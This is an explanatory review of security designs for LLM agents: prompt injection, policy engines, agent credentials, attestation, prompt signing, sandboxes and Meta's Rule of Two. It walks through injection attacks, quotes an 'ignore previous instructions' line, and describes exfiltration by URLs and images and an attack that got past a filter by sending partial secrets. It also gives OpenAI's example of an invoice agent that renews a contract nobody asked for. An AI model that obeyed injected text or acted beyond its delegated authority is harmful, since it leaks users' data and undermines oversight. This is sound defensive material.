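# Security architectures for LLM agents: deterministic controls and reasoning-based defences

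## What goes wrong when an agent reads untrusted text

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, controls a set of software tools. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the model chooses and calls tools until the task is done. It might search a mailbox, open a web page, send a message or pay a bill. The agent acts with the user's access to accounts and files, and it reads a lot of text that the user did not write. A stranger who can place words in that text can sometimes steer the agent. Security researchers have worked on this problem since 2022, and Google, Microsoft and others have published designs for containing it. These designs use fixed rules in ordinary software around the model, and models trained to recognise attacks.

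### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes the usual design of an agent and gives an example used from here on. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. The agent then works in a loop.

1. The program starts a conversation history. First comes a system message, in which the developer tells the model what it is for and how to behave. The user's request follows.
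2. The program turns the history into a single string of text and passes it to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. Here one tool reads emails and another sends them.
3. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that a named tool run with stated arguments. In this case it requests the recent emails about the project.
4. The program runs the tool and adds the result, the full text of those emails, to the history.
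5. The program passes the longer history back to the model, which now requests a second tool call: send an email, to the manager, containing this summary. The loop continues until the model produces a closing reply to the user.

The model only outputs text. The surrounding program controls whether a requested tool call is executed, so a check can be placed between steps 3 and 4. The emails return to the model in the same string as the user's request.

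Now suppose a stranger wrote one of the emails. It mentions the project and contains a line telling the reader to ignore previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. At step 5 the model reads this line together with everything else. If the model treats the line as an instruction, its next tool call sends private mail to the stranger. The mail server accepts the request because it is valid and comes from an authorised account.

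### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

This attack is a prompt injection: someone plants instructions in text the agent reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The name spread through Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a blog post about a demonstration by Riley Goodside. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore the request and output a taunt, and the model output the taunt. (Willison later credited the term to a Twitter user who had coined it four months before.)

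In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing, perhaps a customer trying to talk a company's chatbot out of its rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read while working for someone else, and that user is the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and showed it working on real products. Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the page open in a user's browser, and they found that text on the page which the user could not see was enough to redirect the chatbot. They noted that an attacker can also email the text to an assistant that processes mail, hide it in an image, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. An assistant that both reads and sends email could pass an injection on to other people's assistants, as a computer worm does.

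Some writers see little use in distinguishing direct from indirect injection, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one term for both. But the indirect form causes more trouble for agents, because their work includes reading other people's text. Untrusted data is any content that the agent's user or operator did not write or vouch for, including web pages, incoming mail and many tool results. If an agent saves a "fact" from a malicious document to its long-term memory, the injection can reappear weeks later in an unrelated conversation.

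### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. In Willison's example, a program looks up a user by pasting whatever the visitor typed between two quotation marks in a command. An attacker types a quotation mark, which ends the quoted text early, and then a command to delete the table of users. The database treats the result as two commands and runs both.

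Programmers have a dependable fix, the parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name should go, and sends the name separately. The command's structure is settled before the name arrives, so nothing in the name can become a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had concluded that this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how current models work.

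Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data in a database query, whereas a model reading natural language has no equivalent and has learned to follow instructions wherever they appear. "Please forward this to the auditors" may be an order to the agent or part of a message the agent should summarise. The words are the same in both cases, and only their origin determines which it is.

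In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a run of text. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its own. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what those attacks can do.

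Developers have a partial substitute for a grammar. They wrap each piece of text in role tags, which mark it as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool, and they train models to give tool output less authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests whether models rely on these tags to tell roles apart. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained small classifiers to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same, the classifiers could learn only the tag's effect. The researchers then applied them to text whose style did not match its tag. In one open model, when text was written in the style of the model's own reasoning but tagged as user input, the classifiers gave an average probability of 85% that it was reasoning and 2% that it was user input.

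The same confusion predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. Style also appears to affect whether an attack succeeds. In a related attack, which plants fake reasoning for the model to mistake for its own, rewording the fake reasoning in a neutral style while keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. An attacker can exploit a model that classifies text by its style, because the attacker chooses the wording.

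Some researchers are still trying to give models a real boundary between instructions and data, and *ASIDE* (2025) describes an attempt to build one into the model's architecture. The paper uses a test that places an unrelated instruction in either the part of the input reserved for instructions or the part reserved for data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first position but not in the second. Narisetty and colleagues, reviewing earlier measurements of this kind, report that current models do not separate instructions from data well enough to rely on, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably fixes this.

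### Rogue actions and leaked data

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) divides the resulting harm into two kinds. Rogue actions are things an agent does that are unintended, harmful or against policy. Sensitive data disclosure occurs when the agent reveals private information to someone who should not have it. The forwarded email in the running example is both a rogue action and a disclosure of sensitive data.

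Data can also leave by routes less visible than email, which a rule covering only the email tool would miss. An injected instruction can make the agent visit a URL containing a secret, which the attacker's server then logs. It can also make the agent include an image in its reply whose URL contains the secret, so that the user's browser sends the secret to the attacker when it tries to load the image.

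An agent can take rogue actions even when nobody is attacking it. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update", and the agent sends confidential material to the wrong Mike. An agent may also misread the buttons on a complicated website and buy something by accident. Costa and colleagues say of their own system that, even when all the data is trustworthy, models misread what the user wants and make unnecessary tool calls. Software that looks for malicious text would not stop the email to the wrong Mike, because there is no malicious text to detect. A rule requiring the user's approval before the agent sends confidential material to a new recipient would apply whether that recipient was the wrong Mike or an attacker.

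### Fixed rules and learned judgement

A deterministic control is a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, that ordinary software enforces outside the model and that always gives the same result for the same input. Google places such rules in a policy engine, which intercepts each tool call and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. A reasoning-based defence relies on a model's learned judgement. Developers may train the agent's own model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore such attacks, or use a separate classifier, called a guard model, to screen the agent's inputs and outputs.

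Díaz and colleagues think neither fixed rules nor a model's judgement is enough alone. Fixed rules do not account for context. In the running example, the user and the attacker both want the agent to send an email after reading a document, so a rule about that action either blocks both the summary and the attack or allows both. People can write more precise rules, but they cannot foresee every situation a general-purpose agent will meet. A model can weigh the context, and might notice that forwarding the top email in the mailbox has nothing to do with a project summary. But attackers can fool models, often in ways nobody predicted, so a model's judgement cannot be guaranteed. Google therefore uses both, and relies on the rules to limit the damage when the model's judgement fails.

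Few specialists would dispute that deterministic controls and reasoning-based defences both have weaknesses, but they disagree about how far to rely on learned judgement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that any general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while both the agent and its defences rely on current language models, and they would rather build agents that can do less. David C likewise wants designers to put more effort into safeguards that involve no language model.

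Google's paper organises its advice under three principles:

- An agent must have well-defined human controllers, the people whose instructions it is authorised to follow, and must be able to tell their instructions from all other input.
- An agent's powers must have limits that fit its purpose and the amount of risk its controllers will accept.
- An agent's actions, and where feasible its planning, must be open to inspection.

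### The reference monitor

The idea of placing a fixed check between a program and the things it can affect is much older than language models. Security engineers call such a check a reference monitor and trace it to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. A reference monitor compares every attempted access with a policy and refuses whatever the policy does not allow. It must meet three requirements, which Narisetty and colleagues use as a checklist for agents.

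The monitor must always be invoked. In an agent, every tool call must pass through it, along with anything else that can carry data out. The image that loads automatically in the user's browser violates this requirement, because the transfer involves no tool call and bypasses the monitor.

The check must be tamper-proof, so that an attacker who has taken over the model's reasoning still cannot change the rules or switch off the check. An agent that can edit files on the machine where its rules are stored would fail this requirement.

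The mechanism must also be small enough for people to check all of it and verify that it works as intended. A few hundred lines of code can meet this standard, but a language model with billions of learned parameters cannot, which is the main argument for keeping models out of the final decision. Narisetty and colleagues add that the requirement is already hard to meet when a language model writes the policy, even if simple code enforces it.

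A monitor can meet all three requirements and still let an attack through, because it only enforces the policy it has. If the policy allows any email within the company, an injection can make the agent send salary data to the wrong colleague.

### The usual threat model

Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker can do, which security researchers specify in a threat model. Narisetty and colleagues set out the one now standard for agents. The defence must protect the integrity of consequential actions (those that change something, spend money or send data out) and the confidentiality of the data the agent can reach. The system message and the user's own words are trusted, and everything else is untrusted, including web pages, files, tool results, saved memories and the output of other agents. The attacker controls at least one of these untrusted sources but cannot alter the model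 or the software that enforces the rules. In the running example, the attacker needs only the user's email address.

Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows. Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole design, including its defences, and tailors the attack to it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, assume an attacker who doesn't know which defence is running and sees only whether each attempt succeeds, which is closer to the position of a stranger posting fake hotel reviews.

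Two of the trusted items are less reliable than they seem. A user can paste in text from a malicious website, so part of the user's message may come from an attacker. Costa and colleagues also trust the descriptions that tell the model what each tool does. That is reasonable when a company writes its own tools, but less so when a user installs third-party tools, whose descriptions Díaz and colleagues warn may be deceptive.

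### How AgentDojo measures attacks and defences

Many of the figures quoted for agent defences come from AgentDojo, a benchmark built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has working tools and invented data, along with a list of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a list of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting and plants the injection where an outsider could plausibly have written it. The workspace has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which gives 240 pairs. The first version of the benchmark had 97 tasks and 629 pairs, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026)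 reports over 900 pairs.

Debenedetti and colleagues define three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of pairs of user task and attacker's goal in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Ordinary code computes all three by checking the state of the simulated environment afterwards, such as whether money was moved or an email was sent. The designers decided against using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

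The scores have to be read together, because an agent can resist attacks without being useful. If the agent in the running example sends the summary and nothing else, it earns credit for utility under attack. If it also forwards the private email, the attack succeeds and the agent earns no credit. If it stops at the first odd-looking sentence, both the attack and the task fail. An agent that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. An agent too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions would also score close to zero, which may be why the more capable models tended to be easier to attack in the original 2024 tests.

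Success rates in those tests also varied widely around the average. Attacks on GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack setting, where attackers wrote much of what the agent read. One travel goal, which required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details, never succeeded.

The position of the injection matters as much as the setting. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo with the same malicious text placed either in a tool's output, which is the usual test, or in the tool's description. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. Moving the text reversed the safety ranking of 35 of the 78 pairs of models. A low attack success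 rate on the standard test is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe when it loads tools written by strangers.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) documents cases in the benchmark where the injection overwrites information the user's task depends on. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the injection has replaced the bill's contents, no agent can complete the task, even if it resists the attack, so measured utility under attack is too low. The standard attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Ma and colleagues found that one classifier blocked every standard injection aimed at an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28% of attacks succeeded when they used adaptive injections.

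## Establishing who controls an agent

Google's first principle is that an agent must have well-defined human controllers and be able to distinguish their instructions from all other input. As part of this principle, Díaz and colleagues want the system to get a controller's explicit confirmation before critical or irreversible actions. An agent that serves a group also needs its own identity and rules about what each member may tell it to do.

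### When several people share an agent

Suppose a company puts the email agent in a team's chat channel and gives it access to every member's mailbox. A new employee asks for the latest on a project, and the agent answers with a passage from the director's private email. This leak happens without an attack, because the agent uses the director's permissions to answer someone else's question.

To prevent this, the software has to record which member made each request and apply that member's permissions. Díaz and colleagues also want members to be able to grant narrower permissions to a shared agent than to a personal one. The agent's memory needs similar separation, so that what it learns from one member, or from that member's documents, does not affect its work for a colleague. Díaz and colleagues suggest that even a single user's memories may need separating by context. If members can share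 custom prompts, anyone who adopts a colleague's prompt should be able to see how it changes the agent's behaviour.

Ordinary software can do most of this. A login identifies the person, and a database can keep each person's memories apart. Telling instructions from data in the model's input is much harder. Díaz and colleagues suggest that developers ask whether their agent can clearly distinguish trusted user input from untrusted content. Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, objects that the only correct answer is no, and that the question implies a solution that does not exist. Díaz and colleagues concede this elsewhere in their paper.

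Engineers know how to meet only one of the two requirements in Google's first principle. Most work on agent identity addresses that one, by establishing outside the model who asked for a task and what that request permits the agent to do.

### From a request to a credential

Programs access services by presenting credentials, such as passwords, keys or tokens. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for companies, describes a way to tie an agent's credentials to its current task.

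1. A person or another system asks the agent to do something. The request creates a task, usually represented by a token. The token identifies who asked and which running copy of the agent will do the work, and it can also record the task's purpose and limits.
2. When the agent needs a service, the software around the model exchanges the task token for a narrower credential. This lasts a short time and covers one resource and one action. The company can refuse the exchange, before the agent has reached anything sensitive.
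3. The service checks who is acting and what they may do. For a consequential action, the check also covers the task's scope, current policy and any approval the action needs.
4. If the work turns out to need more access than the task allows, the agent must stop and request a new grant.
5. When the task ends, its temporary credentials expire and the company reviews any lasting effects.

OpenAI wants every access request to establish who or what is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what bounds, and how another system can verify and audit those details. When several agents share a key, the service cannot even identify which one is acting, because they all send the same key.

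In the running example, the task token would name the user and allow the agent to read mail about the project and send a message to the manager. If the injected line made the model request an email to a stranger, the mail service would reject the request because the agent would have no credential for that recipient. But this works only if the mail service can issue such a narrow credential. If it offers only a single permission to send mail to anyone, the request would pass every check and the stranger would receive the private email.

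OpenAI warns that a token already issued to another service may keep working after the agent's task has stopped, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. A company responding to an incident therefore has to stop the task and revoke its credentials, then check that any work the agent passed on has stopped too.

### The invoice agent

OpenAI illustrates the difference between access and authority with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Invoice processing depends on the service, so the agent tries to renew it. The agent's credential is valid, and the company's rules may permit both the vendor and the amount. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, and nobody asked the agent to do that.

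An employee in this position would recognise renewal as a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would stop, because renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal serves its task and try to pay. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to its assigned task and require independent approval for any new commitment.

How well the remedy works depends on how precisely someone writes down the task. The renewal fits a scope of "pay approved vendors up to a set amount", but it fails if each payment must match an approved invoice, which ordinary software can check. OpenAI reports no measurements of how often companies manage to write scopes this precise, or how often such scopes block legitimate work.

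### Standards for agent identity

For these checks to work across companies, services need a common way to recognise agents. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose one in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. They work at OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and several security companies, and wrote the document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. They treat an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running program, and apply existing workload standards instead of inventing a new protocol.

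Each agent gets a unique identifier and a short-lived cryptographic credential that proves the identifier belongs to that agent. Kasselman and colleagues advise against fixed API keys, which typically last a long time and work for anyone who copies them.

An agent gets permission to act for a user through OAuth, the system behind the web pages where you approve an app's access to your calendar. The user logs in to an authorisation server and approves the access, so the agent never needs the user's password. The server gives the agent a code, and the agent proves its identity and exchanges the code for an access token. The token identifies both the agent and the user, and the service must consider both when deciding whether to allow a request.

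An access token often works for many transactions, so a thief who finds one in a log file could reuse it for a larger payment. Kasselman and colleagues therefore recommend that services exchange it internally for a transaction token, which is tied to details such as the amount and fails if anyone changes them.

They also require that the language model never has access to credentials, so that an injection cannot make the model reveal them. This does not prevent misuse of the credentials, because the model can still request a harmful tool call and the surrounding program will attach the credential.

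The hardest step is translating a task stated in ordinary language, such as "summarise the project emails for my manager", into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen before the agent requests access, but they place the method outside the scope of their document. In the invoice example, this translation determines whether the agent can renew the subscription.

The work is still at an early stage. At an IETF meeting in June 2026, Yaron Sheffer supported taking it up but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards". He found it unclear how its workload identification and OAuth parts fit together. According to the notes of a July meeting of the IETF group on workload identity, several participants backed the draft, one opposed it for conflating definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload. By September the group had adopted the proposal by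 Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, but neither is a finished standard.

Agents started by other agents can also be hard to identify. At the July meeting, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that launched them, so every request appears to come from the same source. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes a similar problem on platforms that host many agents for one customer. Carleton, an engineer at Anthropic, observes that the employee who creates an agent usually lacks the authority to issue credentials for it. As a result, all of the customer's agents end up sharing one credential, and actions cannot be traced to a particular agent.

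Carleton proposes that the platform give each agent a permanent identifier and sign a statement of its identity whenever the agent requests access to a service. An administrator would configure each service once to trust the platform, and the service would then accept new agents without registering each one. The proposal is exploratory, and many of its sections are unwritten. It covers agents acting on their own behalf but not agents acting for a user.

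The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards and open-source protocols, and to advance research on agent security and identity. The main document on identity so far is a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. When it released the paper in February, NIST (2026) asked for comments on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and how to ensure that nobody can later deny an agent's actions. It also asked about controls against prompt injection.

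The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a description of a conference talk. In a post based on those comments, NIST observed that many of the problems are ones identity systems have had for decades. The agency has since published a summary of the responses, but NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, its page for the project, still describes a possible project whose scope it is trying to settle. (NIST now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where it used to write "AI".)

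### Attesting what runs, and what it does

A credential shows which agent is making a request. Attestation adds signed evidence about the agent's software, such as measurements showing that nobody has altered it. Kasselman and colleagues suggest checking such evidence before issuing an agent's credentials, which could catch an attacker who had swapped the agent's program for another.

Prompt injection lets an attacker direct an agent without altering its program. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe what they call a hijacked authorised agent, which follows an attacker's instructions but passes every identity check because it runs the right software under a legitimate user's credentials. They studied the problem on shared supercomputers, where one user's agent may read files that another user has planted.

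Their system, AEGIS, attests the agent's behaviour instead. Each agent receives a signed profile of the files, network addresses and tools it may use, with limits on how much data it may read or send. A monitor on each machine watches the agent's requests to the operating system and sends signed reports to a central verifier, which compares them with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, removes some of its access, suspends it or shuts it down.

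AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that Li and colleagues implemented, typically in less than a second, and raised no false alarms on the legitimate work they tested. But the profiles alone caught only 75% of attacks, and detection reached 100% when the researchers added a detector for known injection patterns. Li and colleagues criticise other defences for relying on known patterns, which attackers can disguise, and the same criticism applies to this detector. AEGIS also responds after an action has taken place. It can interrupt the copying of a large dataset, but a password could be stolen before the next report.

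### Signing prompts

Other researchers want to attach proof of origin to the instructions. A digital signature is a code computed from a text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact text. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) sign each prompt an agent handles, using a platform made by Rajagopalan's company.

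When an agent splits a request into smaller steps, Rajagopalan and Rao treat each step as a new prompt derived from an earlier one. Every prompt carries its text, an identifier, a link to its parent, a policy and a signature over all of these, along with a copy of the user's original request. The policy lists allowed resources, forbidden resources and other constraints. A derived prompt may use a resource only if the parent prompt, the tool and the organisation all allow it and none forbids it. Where constraints differ, the strictest applies. Permissions can therefore shrink from one step to the next but never grow. Rajagopalan and Rao prove this from the fact that the overlap of two sets is never larger than either set. Before a tool runs, ordinary software checks the signature and the policy.

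The policy provides the useful guarantee against growing permissions. The signatures protect less than they seem to, because the key belongs to the agent. In the running example, the agent signs the user's request as the first prompt. The model then reads the malicious email and derives a new step, sending the top email to an outside address, and the agent signs that too. The signature is valid and the link to the user's request is genuine, so the email goes out unless the policy forbids that address. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method does not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions.

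They also sign the agent's history. They combine each new entry with a fingerprint of everything before it, so any later change is detectable. This would reveal a false line inserted into the stored conversation. It would not flag the malicious email, because the real mail tool returned it in response to a real request and the history records it accurately.

Rajagopalan and Rao report 100% detection and no false positives across six categories of attack. They do not say how many attacks they tried, and they leave the full details of the evaluation for appendices to be published later. Detection in one category, where the attacker rephrases a forbidden request, depends on an optional check that scores how far a step has drifted from the user's request, possibly using a language model. The result for that category is therefore not a cryptographic guarantee.

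An example from Rajagopalan and Rao shows how much their method depends on the policy. An agent searches for login files, lists a folder and tries to read "cred.txt". They write that a rule against names matching "\*credential\*" blocks the last step, but under ordinary wildcard matching it would not, because "cred.txt" does not contain "credential". A separate list of allowed files might still stop the agent. Rajagopalan and Rao name policy writing as the method's biggest limitation.

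### Text the user pasted in

A stronger scheme would give each user a personal key and accept instructions only from messages signed with it. An outsider could no longer pose as the user. But users often paste in text they did not write. Suppose a programmer copies a suggested fix from a web forum into a request to a coding agent, and the copied text includes a line telling the agent to upload the project's passwords. The programmer signs the whole message, including that line. The signature proves who sent the message, but not that the sender read or understood all of it.

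The program could mark pasted text as untrusted data, but sometimes the user wants the agent to follow it, as with a checklist from a colleague. The program can detect that the user pasted the text, but not whether they meant it as instructions.

An agent that summarises emails must read unsigned text even if its user never pastes anything, because other people wrote the emails. Software can check the signature on the user's request, but the model still reads the request and the emails together. A note marking a passage as validly signed would be another tag like those Ye and colleagues tested, and the cryptography does not ensure that the model acts on it.

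## Limiting what an agent may do

Credentials and signatures can establish who sent a request, but the model may still follow instructions in a stranger's email. Google's second principle, that an agent's powers must have limits, is meant to reduce the harm if it does.

### Privilege that changes with the task

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its job requires. An administrator can usually set that access once for conventional software, because the job stays the same. A payroll program, for example, reads the staff database and issues payments every month, and never needs anyone's calendar. A general-purpose agent needs different access for different tasks, since it might plan a holiday in the morning and tidy a folder in the afternoon. If the administrator grants everything the agent could ever need, it can delete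 files while planning the holiday.

Díaz and colleagues want an agent's permissions to change with its task. In their example, an agent helping with creative writing loses permission to delete files until the task ends. They think agents need tighter limits than people or ordinary programs because models make reasoning errors and may use an open-ended range of tools and services.

These changing permissions also need a fixed upper limit. Google wants people to be able to define this limit and software to be able to enforce it, and an agent must not be able to raise its own privileges beyond what someone authorised in advance. For example, a research agent should not be able to modify financial accounts. Users must also be able to see and revoke the authority they have delegated.

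Something has to work out which permissions each task needs. The only way Willison could think of was to add another AI model that adjusts permissions to suit the apparent task. He considered that risky, because a prompt injection could influence the second model too. His objection holds whenever that model reads untrusted data. An attacker can't influence a model that reads only the user's request, but the request may not contain enough information to set the permissions. For example, "Do what Alice asks in her email" doesn't specify which tools the agent will need.

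### How a policy engine decides

Google enforces its limits with a policy engine. Suppose a user asks an agent to order an office chair.

1. The model requests a tool call to buy a particular chair for $240.
2. The policy engine intercepts the request before the purchase tool runs.
3. The engine finds the rules that apply. A rule can take account of the action's inherent risk, such as whether it spends money or is irreversible. It can also consider the context and the agent's earlier actions, including whether the agent has recently read untrusted data.
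4. Google's example rule blocks any purchase above $500 and requires the user's confirmation between $100 and $500. The chair falls in the middle range, so the engine asks the user.
5. If the user agrees, the tool runs. The engine would have allowed a $60 keyboard without asking and blocked a $900 desk.

An injection that persuades the model to buy a $2,000 gift card fails however it is worded, because the engine checks only the amount. Engineers can test such a rule before using it and audit its results afterwards. Willison, who distrusts defences based on a model's judgement, likes this part of Google's design. He also approves of asking users to confirm only risky actions, since people who must confirm everything soon click "yes" without reading.

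A rule that checks each purchase separately doesn't limit total spending. An injection could make the agent complete twenty purchases of $95 each, spending $1,900 without triggering the rule. Google's design lets rules take earlier actions into account, so the engine could keep a running total, but someone has to anticipate the problem and write that rule.

### When "read, then send" is the task

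An engine can easily compare a price with a limit, but deciding whether an agent should send an email is harder. Another of Google's example rules stops an agent from sending external email just after it has processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves. In the running example, the stranger's address is probably not on any list of suspicious sources, so this rule would not apply.

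The company could extend the rule to all mail from outside. The engine would then stop the agent from forwarding the private email to the stranger. But it would also stop the agent from sending the summary to an outside contractor at the user's request, because in both cases the agent reads an email and then sends one.

If a rule let this task send mail only to the manager, the attacker could no longer choose the recipient but might still influence the contents, perhaps by making the agent include a confidential medical letter that the manager has no right to see.

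### Blast radius and the placement of controls

No set of rules will cover everything, so a company also needs to estimate how much harm an agent could still do. OpenAI offers three measures for this in its guide for companies.

- The **reachable surface** is everything the agent can get at: the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
- The **effective blast radius** is the harm that remains possible once the security controls are in force.
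- The **maximum completed effect** is the most consequential thing the agent can bring about before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

OpenAI applies these measures to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. The agent's reachable surface is large because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. If a person must approve every reply, the agent cannot send one on its own. But it may already have read a sensitive record, and the data might leave by another permitted path, such as a web search with a customer's details in the query. OpenAI therefore advises companies to restrict both what the agent reads and what it can send.

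OpenAI also advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. Payment systems should enforce spending limits, code repositories should reject unsafe changes, and network controls should stop sensitive data from reaching unapproved destinations. This matters because an agent often has several ways to produce the same effect. For example, a spending rule attached to the purchase tool doesn't stop an agent from buying through the shop's website in a browser, but a limit on the payment card covers both routes. OpenAI warns in particular about giving an agent both a shell, which runs arbitrary commands, and unrestricted network access, because the agent could use them to bypass controls on its other tools.

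In another OpenAI example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a company's private code repository. The agent may read the code, run company-approved tests and submit a draft pull request, which is a proposed change for others to review. The repository contains text directing it to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. OpenAI considers instructions to the model a weak defence here. The repository's rules should block the unsafe changes, and the agent has no permission to merge its work into the main code. It might still waste time or propose something harmful, but the harm would not reach production.

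A company has to review such limits when its tools change. An update may allow a read-only connector to write data, so OpenAI recommends that companies keep new actions disabled until the responsible owner has reviewed them. It also recommends testing tools in combination, because a tool that reads private data and another that sends messages can together leak data even if neither could do so alone.

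### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files a program can use and which network addresses it can contact. These limits apply whichever tool the agent uses, so they can stop an action that a check on tool calls would miss because it is buried in a script. OpenAI warns that the software running the agent loop, which it calls a harness, does not inherently sandbox anything.

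Network restrictions can also prevent an agent from doing its job. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) ran small tests of a coding agent, and some of the tasks required it to upload a report to an approved service. In the attacks, instructions planted in material such as project documentation told the agent to do something harmful, such as sending a secret to the same service. A sandbox with no network access prevented every measured harm, but it also blocked every legitimate upload, so the agent completed only 6 of 8 attack-free runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in a larger set.

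Singh and Srinivasa then added a program outside the sandbox to deliver requests addressed to the approved service. The uploads worked again, but the program also delivered secrets because it checked only the address, not the contents. Next they tried a filter that refused any message containing a complete line from a file of secrets. The agent could do all its legitimate work, but two attacks in the larger set got past the filter by sending only part of a line.

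Specifying what a legitimate report could contain worked better. A rule requiring an exact match blocked the attack but also rejected harmless differences in formatting. A rule that tolerated those differences accepted the report and still blocked the attack, but it was tested in four runs with one model, and no attacker tried to adapt to it. Someone must also know in advance what the message should look like, which is possible for a status report but hardly possible for a free-form summary of someone's email.

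### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers may want a simpler test than a detailed policy for every tool. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) provides one, intended for use until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. Within a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- \[A\] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- \[B\] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
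- \[C\] It can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the model, such as a file, a database or a bank balance. A new session begins with an empty context window, the text that the model takes as input. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously. Either a person must approve its actions or there must be another reliable check.

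Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. A spam email tells it to collect the private contents of the user's inbox and send them to the attacker. The theft requires all three properties, so a developer can prevent it by restricting any one of them:

- **Restrict untrustworthy inputs \[BC\].** Email-Bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, and the spam never reaches the model.
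- **Remove private data and sensitive systems \[AC\].** Email-Bot runs in a test environment, for example. The model may follow the malicious instruction, but it has nothing valuable to send.
- **Restrict changes and communication \[AB\].** Email-Bot can read everything, but it can send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

Each choice has a drawback. An assistant without access to private data cannot summarise a real inbox. One that reads only friends' mail will miss a message from a new customer, and a friend might still forward a stranger's email. Restricting recipients suits the running example best, because the task needs only one recipient, the manager. But Email-Bot can still send mail, so its safety depends on who is on the trusted-recipient list and, as Singh and Srinivasa's experiment shows, on what the messages contain.

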